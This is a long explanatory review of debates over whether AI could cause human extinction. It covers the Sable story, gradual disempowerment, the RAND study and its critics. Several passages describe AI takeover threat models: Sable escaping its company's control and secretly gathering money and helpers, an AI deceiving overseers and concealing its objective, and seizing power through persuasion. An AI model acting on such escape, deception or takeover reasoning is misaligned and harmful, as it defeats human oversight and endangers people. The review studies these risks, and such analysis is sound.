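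A superintelligence might also discover for itself that killing people is wrong, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final aim can go with any level of intelligence. Müller and Cannon, two philosophers whom Bales and colleagues discuss, accept this for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at achieving goals. But they argue that a truly dangerous AI would need a richer kind of intelligence, which would lead it to question its goals and drop immoral ones. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without coming to reject their immoral goals, so it isn't clear why an AI would have to.

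Humans might instead reach a compromise with an AI they could not defeat. Carlsmith considers this possible but doubts it would last, because an AI with long-term aims would have continuing reasons and many opportunities to increase its share of power.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely futures all end in death and that survival would take something like a miracle, though they do not claim complete certainty. They compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but that would be a poor reason to keep quiet. Their view depends on the judgement that an AI would have only weak reasons to spare people. Readers who give even modest odds to an AI that cares slightly about people will arrive at a lower probability of extinction.

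### The story of Sable

The second part of the book tells a story in which all of this happens. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an advanced reasoning model called Sable. Training on hard problems has given Sable some general habits. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the book's description of these habits, which are to pursue knowledge and skill, probe the limits of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. While working on mathematics, Sable starts to seek skills for reasons beyond the problems it has been given.

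Sable then escapes the company's control and secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers. It causes a catastrophe that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI, but it does not try to kill everyone, because it still needs people to keep industry running. Once its own machines can do the work, it uses up the planet, and humanity dies out as a result. The story deals with the problem of timing by putting extinction last, when Sable would lose nothing by people's deaths.

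Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as a concrete illustration of ideas from earlier in the book, not as a forecast of particular events. They think it is easier to predict who will win than how, as in a game against a much stronger chess player. The story shows that the steps can fit together, but it provides no evidence that any of them is likely. A reader who doubts that training would give Sable those habits has no reason to accept what follows from them.

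### Whether an AI can want anything

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) says, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire", and many critics doubt that a machine can have desires. Computational Complexity's blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

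The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to take a similar view. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and he doubted that it had. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", meaning arguments that occur to people when they first consider the subject and that already have well-known replies. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's conclusion, and says he is too uncertain to recommend any position. But because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, he has joined the scientific advisory panel of an institute that Tsimerman founded for mathematical work on AI safety.

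The usual reply is that the argument does not require AI to have feelings. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" to mean that an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. A guided missile wants to hit its target in roughly this sense. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that companies will make AI more driven by training it to solve harder problems, since persistence helps with nearly all of them. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which was trained on general puzzles but showed this persistence in a computer security exercise.

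In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry gives a more careful version of the objection, based on a view he developed with Simon Friederich. He distinguishes two things that people call goals. Animals have lasting drives, above all for self-preservation, because those drives helped their ancestors survive. An AI has narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no sense of self, and a chatbot left alone will wait for a question forever. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because nothing about their future depends on whether they succeed. He compares AI systems to domesticated animals, which breeders shaped for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

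Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection could eventually give AI selfish drives if systems copied themselves in the wild, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can do so. Their argument is strong against anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a desire for power, but weaker against Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't require an evolved instinct. In his account, an AI protects itself because it can't finish its task otherwise, and an ordinary goal set by its makers could be enough to make it do this.

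Boudry's claim that these targets are narrow and short-lived matters more. If they stay that way, an AI will have little reason to seek lasting power. One reader replied under his essay that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. Doing longer tasks is not the same as having lasting aims of one's own, but an AI that runs a project for months has to keep to its goal and deal with obstacles. Commercial demand may therefore lead developers to build the kind of system that Boudry says they have not built.

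Grace accepts that AI systems may have goals but doubts that they will pursue those goals very hard. The dangerous extreme is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever produces the best outcome according to a fixed measure. A thermostat is near the opposite extreme. A maximiser with the thermostat's job might fund research and build a mining empire to keep one room at exactly the right temperature. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are impossibly large, so the question is how close useful AI will come to being one. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house well by following a huge number of simple rules. Such a robot would not tend to look for strange new ways to make the house tidier.

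One reason to expect AI to move towards the dangerous end is that acting on inconsistent preferences can waste money. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace replies that attempts to do so can fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

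She also thinks buyers may not want a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow predictable rules to those who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways, and an AI that caused expensive surprises would lose customers. But this market pressure protects people only from harms that buyers notice and have to pay for. Grace wrote in 2022, when most demand was for systems that turned a request into text or a picture. Companies now sell agents that carry out plans, so demand for goal-directed AI was stronger than it appeared then, though this doesn't show that customers want an AI that pursues its goals without limit.

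### What intelligence can do without experiments

Even a determined superintelligence might lack the knowledge to defeat humanity. Nielsen expects three barriers to limit it: the difficulty of the thinking, the resources required and the need for experiments. Intelligence can reduce the resources needed, but not eliminate them. For example, physicists had to build an enormous accelerator to find the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, although cleverly designed detectors probably reduced the cost.

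Critics most often object that an AI would need to run experiments. They apply this to biology, where scientists still discover whole systems in the human body, and to much else an AI would need to know to take over the world, such as how a particular government would react or whether an untested machine would work. Many experiments also take place in laboratories where people could notice them. Carlsmith notes that computer chip factories cost billions of dollars and that developing new technology can require workers, materials and repeated trials.

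Nielsen does not think the need for experiments will always hold AI back. People discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, largely by thinking through existing ideas about computation. But he also notes that drawing new conclusions from an accurate theory can be hard. As far as he knew in 2023, physicists still could not derive the standard equations of fluid flow from quantum mechanics, despite decades of studying water from first principles.

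These barriers are a stronger objection to stories in which an AI thinks for a few days and invents an unstoppable weapon than to stories of a slower takeover. Hacking, persuasion and trade use knowledge that people already have, and an AI that needed experiments could pay people to do them or openly propose research that was useful for other reasons. It would have even less need for secrecy if companies and governments had already put it in charge of their laboratories and factories.

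## The view that humanity could die out with no one intending it

Some researchers think humanity could die out even if nobody used AI as a weapon and no AI tried to seize power. They expect companies and governments to hand more and more work to machines because they do it better and more cheaply. Each system would do roughly what its owners wanted, but the economy would gradually stop providing for people. Whether this could happen depends less on the aims of AI systems than on how markets, governments and voters would behave over many years.

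Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters at least as much as deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

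### What happens when institutions stop needing people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Many people grow, ship and brew coffee because it earns them a living, and their customers can mostly pay for it because they do useful work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do almost any mental work better than people might leave them no other work to move to. Most people would then lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

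Governments could drift in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI profits. Like Amodei, they worry about automated forces that would never refuse an order.

A less familiar argument concerns culture. Harmful ideas have always spread, but communities that adopted a ruinous one tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most of culture, an ideology could keep spreading even while it destroyed the people who believed in it.

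The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make the state responsible for supporting people just when it has less reason to listen to them. Citizens would depend on the government for income after losing their own economic hold over it. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the money on lobbying and on winning over the public.

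Competition drives all this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Workers take years to train, and employing them brings payroll taxes and safety rules, whereas a company can copy software almost at once. When people expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the machines even more. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind those that go ahead, so the process could end in human extinction without anyone wanting it.

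Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described an earlier version in which AI is most useful for goals that people can measure quickly, and these goals are often poor substitutes for what people want. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, which would have measurable goals of its own. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

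### From job losses to starvation

Critch and Tsimerman compress the process into a few years in their story of unintentional omnicide. First, businesses hand their correspondence to language models. Robots then become household helpers and friends, and many people come to believe that the robots are conscious, partly because some owners train them to argue that they are. More and more countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons, promising to donate their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon produce and buy most of the world's goods, and they outnumber human voters. In region after region, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops, until people have too little food and cannot change course.

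Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every link in a causal chain like this needs its own argument. This chain has at least six links.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Machines do nearly all paid work | AI and robots that cost less than people in almost every job, including manual ones |
| Machines become the main consumers | Laws that let AI own property, or owners who let it spend without limit |
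| People lose political power | Votes for machines, or leaders who follow AI advice against their own supporters |
| Farmland goes to other uses | Machine industry so large that deserts and other poor land are not enough |
| Most people starve | Too little welfare, charity or private farming to feed them |
| The last survivors die | Nobody left anywhere with land, wealth or a food supply |

Property rights for AI are especially important to the story, because without them a robot's earnings belong to its owner, who would spend some of them on food. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, sees no reason competition would lead to such rights, since an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profit. Critch and Tsimerman's robots gain their rights through human sympathy, which is possible but has nothing to do with market pressure.

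The step from unemployment to hunger is also uncertain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a pathway from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people who cannot afford to survive. It places most of the remedies late in that pathway, where they would ensure that people's needs are met. An economy run by robots could presumably feed everyone at little cost, so people would starve only if nobody with the power to feed them chose to do so.

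Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A calculation with invented figures shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth, and automated businesses that no longer serve anyone own the other 1%. People spend much of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The businesses reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 20%. After about 34 years each side owns half, although people are more than five times as rich as at the start. After 69 years people are about 29 times as rich as at the start, but they own only 1% of the wealth.

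Those people can easily afford anything that machines can make in unlimited quantities. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price rose in line with total wealth, people could afford only about 1% of it. If fertile, that land could still feed hundreds of millions of people with present farming methods. The result would be mass death or a much smaller population, but not extinction unless the human share kept falling. The share would not fall if people saved as much as the businesses did and had AI that invested equally well.

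### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She argues that a series of lesser events could be as final as the single decisive event in Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

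Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have destroyed public trust, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackouts. The attack is deliberate, so the example only partly illustrates unintended harm, but the attackers need not have wanted anything like the final result.

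Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, let alone that everyone would die. Her scenario also fits poorly with the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the automated economy is dangerous because it keeps working without people, since the survivors would need one another's labour again if that economy broke down.

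### Why people might not stop it

All of this would happen in public and probably over years, which Davidson thinks gives people a good chance of stopping it. Wages might disappear, but some people would still own the machines and collect the income, and governments could tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves. He also points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems advised them honestly, these people would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

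Davidson therefore expects a small elite to end up with extreme power. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than a future in which developers solve alignment and everyone loses power anyway. Most people might suffer terribly under such an elite, but its members would survive.

One reply is that ownership may protect people less than it seems to, because it depends on a state willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could starve, since the aristocrats did not go hungry.

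The warning signs might also come late. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers might therefore see little reason to resist while they still had the power to strike. Countries that acted early could fall behind those that did not. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that handing work over to AI would eventually become irreversible. He imagined a workforce of 100 billion AI systems, much more powerful than the humans who had delegated to them and able to block any attempt to reverse this.

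Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who profit from giving AI more control adopt beliefs that justify it. More cautious people use AI less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. This version requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time without seeking power. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment.

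Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out organised resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many ways one harm can worsen another, but few ways harm can provoke people to fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

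The historical cases don't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička accepts that the early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect states with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Resistance could also lead to violent conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a better reason to doubt that the decline would be quiet than to expect a safe outcome.

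### Whether the argument reaches extinction

Kulveit and colleagues devote most of their argument to disempowerment. They say only briefly that it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Their reason is that people need substantial resources to live well. One of their images of absolute disempowerment is cattle on an industrial farm, which have no control over their lives but are fed.

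In 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, and he thought the last survivors would most likely die in the 2040s. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that humans are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control the future.

In Christiano's slow scenario, humans survive and spread through the stars but have little say in what happens there. In the comments on his post, he said he did not expect badly chosen goals alone to make AI kill people any time soon, because developers could probably train systems to avoid such an obvious failure. He worried about mass killing by systems that had come to seek influence for themselves, and thought they might take over within about a year of things going wrong. This returns to the power-seeking argument, with the slow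 decline making people vulnerable but not killing them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted the decline would last even that long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, while people who could no longer fix them would soon lose almost all control.

Humanity might also dwindle without anyone starving, for example if AI companions replaced partners and families. If each generation were 60% the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 32 generations, or more than 900 years, to fall below a thousand. Extinction would require every community to follow this trend, including those that rejected the technology.

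Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes of death. Pollution comes closest to threatening everyone, because it can reach people who live far from any machine and grow their own food. But any humans who still owned or governed part of the economy would need clean air too, and they would probably have years to notice the damage. This may help explain why RAND found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

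## The view that killing every human is too hard

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains the idea behind this hypothesis, that humans are "simply too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

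One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential threats. People dispute whether these three can represent everything a superintelligence might try. The team did not estimate the probability of extinction by AI because they doubted that such forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. They also assumed a hostile AI instead of asking whether an AI would try to kill everyone, which concedes a point to people who fear AI.

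### Three ways to kill everyone

The team considered three routes to nuclear war, all similar to ones that Maas and colleagues identified: the use of AI in launch decisions, deception of the people who make those decisions, and unauthorised control of the weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

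Nobody knows whether humans would have survived the asteroid impact, which makes the comparison with it less reassuring. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that Ord thinks an asteroid of that size would carry a high risk of extinction, while other researchers expect some populations to live through it. Scientists also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would create. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would still leave billions alive. Another team predicts much milder effects.

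Disease worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. However, the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about it, because an AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether extinction was likely in this case but could not rule it out.

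The history of disease is only a rough guide to this risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. But epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. For engineered diseases, two researchers call the chance of extinction "extremely low", while Ord puts the risk for the coming century at about 1 in 30. The RAND team's reluctance to give a number seems sensible when estimates differ this much.

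Even if AI accelerated ordinary climate change, people would still have somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

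A study with a sceptical reputation thus found a possible counterexample to its own starting point. The study did not treat it as decisive because it identified nothing that AI would add, since people could in theory do the same thing without it. Producing enough gas would also take long enough for people to notice. A producer making ten million tonnes a year would need 30 years to reach 300 million tonnes, and the planet would be warming during that time. An AI would have to hide the factories, the gases and the reason for the warming from governments and scientists around the world.

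The authors also recognise that an attacker might combine methods, so that one reached the people another had missed. The survivors of a first disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one. This limits any case-by-case study, since three attacks that would each fail alone might succeed together. ÓhÉigeartaigh also stresses that one catastrophe can lead to another, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats combined.

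### What an AI would need

From the three cases, the RAND team drew up four requirements for an AI to cause extinction. It would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan in time;
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

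Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. But he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen models that can scheme and deceive.

The four requirements can also serve as warning signs, though some are easier to detect than others. Inspectors could check whether AI systems control dangerous equipment, and researchers can test whether models deceive people. An economy that could run without human workers would be obvious, but companies would have commercial reasons to build one, so people might see it as progress rather than a warning. The objective would be the hardest to detect, because an AI that met the third requirement could conceal it.

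Vermeer rejects the argument that people should stop developing AI because it might cause extinction. He writes that a halt makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they do care. He thinks it would be wrong to give up those benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. This is a judgement about how much risk the benefits are worth, which the three case studies cannot settle. Someone could accept every finding about warheads and gases and still think even a small chance of extinction justified a halt.

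He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent warming gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would reduce other harms that are smaller but more certain.

### How many survivors would be enough

The RAND team is confident partly because so few people would be needed to rebuild the population. A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to last for many generations. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilisation in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there is a reasonable balance of the sexes. A larger group is less likely to suffer from inbreeding or to die out through bad luck.

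Conservation biologists have used higher thresholds for animals. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that a species needs an effective population of 50 to avoid genetic problems in the short term and 500 in the long term. Other biologists have since doubled both figures. Effective population is roughly the number of animals that breed, so the total population has to be larger. Some biologists argue for at least 5,000 adults.

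However, some species have recovered from far lower numbers. Smith and colleagues looked at 141 species of birds and mammals that had fallen below 50 individuals in the wild since 1950. Of the 51 that received direct help, such as protection from predators or moves to better habitat, 61% recovered to at least 100. Of the 90 that received none, only 2% did, and 37% went extinct. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds to hundreds. Conservationists do not choose species at random, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of their help, but it shows that a tiny population can recover when the threats to it ease.

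Human survivors would have no conservationists to look after them, but they could store food, build shelters and search for other groups. It would matter more whether the cause of the disaster was still present. Survivors of a pandemic would be better off than a bird whose predators had never left, but survivors of a hostile AI's first attack might not be, because the AI could attack again.

Some very small human populations have recovered. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* covers 128 Amazonian populations that survived contact with outsiders. Their median low point was 108 people, and a few apparently recovered from fewer than ten. The sample leaves out peoples who disappeared, so it shows that a population of about a hundred can recover, but not how often this happens. Rodriguez also cites today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350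 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly, although they have higher rates of several genetic diseases.

Estimates of the minimum population vary partly because researchers imagine different situations. Some come from people planning space settlements, and *World ships* (2020) compares two approaches. One relies on the history of small communities, which could marry into neighbouring groups and move after a local disaster. The other imagines a closed group that carries everything it owns, has nowhere to go, and so needs more people. Survivors on Earth would be closer to the first case if they could travel and trusted one another, but Rodriguez worries that after a pandemic they might avoid strangers for fear of infection and end up closer to the second.

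Survivors would need skills as well as genetic diversity. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites a simulation in which groups of more than 98 people could reasonably survive, but notes that such work had not dealt with the engineering skills they would need. On a damaged Earth, the essential skill would be getting food. The Franklin expedition of more than 100 fit and well-supplied explorers slowly died in the Arctic in the 19th century, although the Inuit had lived there for millennia. Rodriguez accepts that many people today would be just as helpless, but one to two billion are subsistence farmers, and leftover supplies could feed a small number of survivors for one to ten years while they learned to get food.

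She considers three catastrophes of increasing severity. If half the world's population died and buildings and roads stayed intact, she thinks it "exceedingly unlikely" that everyone else would die within about a generation. If 90% died amid widespread destruction and something like a nuclear winter, she calls extinction "very unlikely". If 99.99% died with similar damage, she calls it "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

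The chance that all the survivors die depends heavily on how many separate groups they form. Suppose they live in groups of 1,000 and each group's fate is independent of the others'. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| Survivors | Groups of 1,000 | Chance that all die out, if each has a 99% chance | Chance that all die out, if each has a 90% chance |
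|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,100 | effectively zero |
| 80,000 | 80 | 45% | about 1 in 4,600 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 92% | 43% |

The middle column fits Rodriguez's best guess well, though 99% is a very pessimistic figure for each group. She makes a similar calculation for eight million survivors and warns that it understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A drought in one valley wouldn't make a drought on another continent much more likely, but a poisoned atmosphere would affect everyone. If there were a 10% chance of a disaster that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were.

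An AI looking for survivors would be a common cause of this kind. Unlike a drought, it could use what it learned from finding one group to find the next. Rodriguez studied what happens after a disaster is over and explicitly set aside the possibility of a second one. Her work is therefore good evidence about a single catastrophe but much weaker evidence about an enemy that keeps attacking.

### Whether an AI would die with its victims

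An AI would have to keep running to hunt survivors, and today's systems could not run for long without people. The RAND team imagined an AI spreading disease with drones and concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable. In that scenario, the AI would kill most of humanity but stop working before it had killed everyone.

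This protects the last survivors much better than it protects everyone else. It would also do little to deter an AI that did not plan to outlast its victims, or a person using AI to commit mass murder. An AI would not have to keep the whole world economy going, only enough electricity, computers and machines to finish the search. It might run for some time on spare parts, just as survivors might live on tinned food, so the outcome could depend on whose supplies lasted longer.

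This protection will weaken as robots take over maintenance, and an AI could wait for that to happen, as Sable does. Today's systems depend on people, which is a strong reason to doubt that one of them could kill everyone, but that reason barely applies to a future AI with factories that run themselves.

This dependence also gives people a way to fight back for as long as it lasts. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI against it. The first two would also hurt people, who need electronics and communications to distribute food and run hospitals. Governments would have to decide quickly and with poor information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith,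 Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that the study gets the order of events wrong. People seldom seize power by killing everyone in the territory they want. They show enough force to make resistance seem pointless. Once an AI was in charge, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could also gain power with little violence, through the kind of persuasion and hired help that Carlsmith describes.

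The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Those deaths amounted to about 0.013% of the population, which the Observatory rounds to 0.01%. Today, 0.013% of the world population would be about a million people. Extinction would require about 8,000 times as many deaths.

The calculation leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the four days of fighting before the bombing, but including them would not change the argument much. Even ten times as many deaths would be little more than 0.1% of the population. A better reason for caution is that the same level of killing can have very different results. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians during the Blitz, a share of the population several times larger than in the Dutch case, and Britain fought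 on. Unlike Britain, the Netherlands had a German army on its soil and little hope of defeating it.

Surrender also requires someone with the authority to order it and a population that expects to live. The Dutch commander could tell his army to stop fighting, but nobody could do that for about 200 countries, several with nuclear weapons. People would have little reason to give in if they believed the AI meant to kill them all, so it would have to hide that intention, or perhaps not have formed it yet. It would also need police and officials to enforce its orders, as the Germans did, or enough robots to replace them.

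In another respect, the Dutch example understates the danger. The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no one outside its control to help.

The history of the occupation supports the Observatory's main point, though its reply does not mention this history. The Nazis were able to murder about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands because they already controlled the country, including its population registers, police and railways. Yet about a quarter survived, many of them in hiding, despite years of determined effort to find them. An AI could search for longer and perhaps watch people more closely. In the discussion under the reply, its defender says that an AI would have billions of years.

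One reader there complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods that could kill everyone. The reader described the study's scope correctly, but anyone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction has to consider both a sudden attack and a slow route in which AI gains control. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

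RAND's findings are more convincing for an attacker who does not already rule the world. Such an attacker would have to reach every isolated community or hide decades of chemical production, and nuclear weapons alone would probably not be enough. For misuse, this suggests that only a very small share of even the deadliest attacks would kill everyone, but it does not suggest that attacks killing billions would be as rare. RAND's researchers are also more concerned than the report's headline conclusion implies. According to the Observatory, they regard two of their three routes to nuclear war as serious risks and think it plausible that various human groups could one day carry out an attack with a new disease.

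The requirements would be different for an AI that governed the world. It would already have the physical systems it needed, it would no longer have to hide anything, and it might not need extinction as an objective. The RAND team says that heating the planet to a lethal degree could not happen unintentionally, because whoever did it would have to conceal it from human observers. That argument holds only while the observers can intervene. If they could not, people could die as a side effect of what the AI did to the environment, a possibility that ÓhÉigeartaigh also raises.

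An AI in control would still have to meet the fourth requirement, because it would need machines that could do the work of the people it killed. But the last few thousand people in remote places would pose little threat to it, and unless it wanted their land, it might have no reason to look for them.

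## The view that extinction scenarios are speculation

The RAND team assumed a hostile AI and asked what it would need to kill everyone. Other critics object to starting there, because they think warnings about extinction are mostly guesses about machines nobody has built. They argue that the warnings are too vague, that the research behind them rests on unexamined assumptions, that the AI industry benefits from the fear, and that AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anyone. Many also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on extinction.

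### Warnings without particulars

Coxon's resignation post drew the first complaint within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that the post offered no proof and nothing regulators could act on, such as a project to shut down, a leader who ignored warning signs or a law that would help. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News added that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

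Lorenz and Krietzberg were asking for evidence of misconduct. A leaked email might prove that a company had been careless, but it would not show that carelessness could kill everyone. Forlini was less severe than the critics she quoted. She thought Coxon's lack of detail might encourage other researchers to speak up without feeling they had to prove everything.

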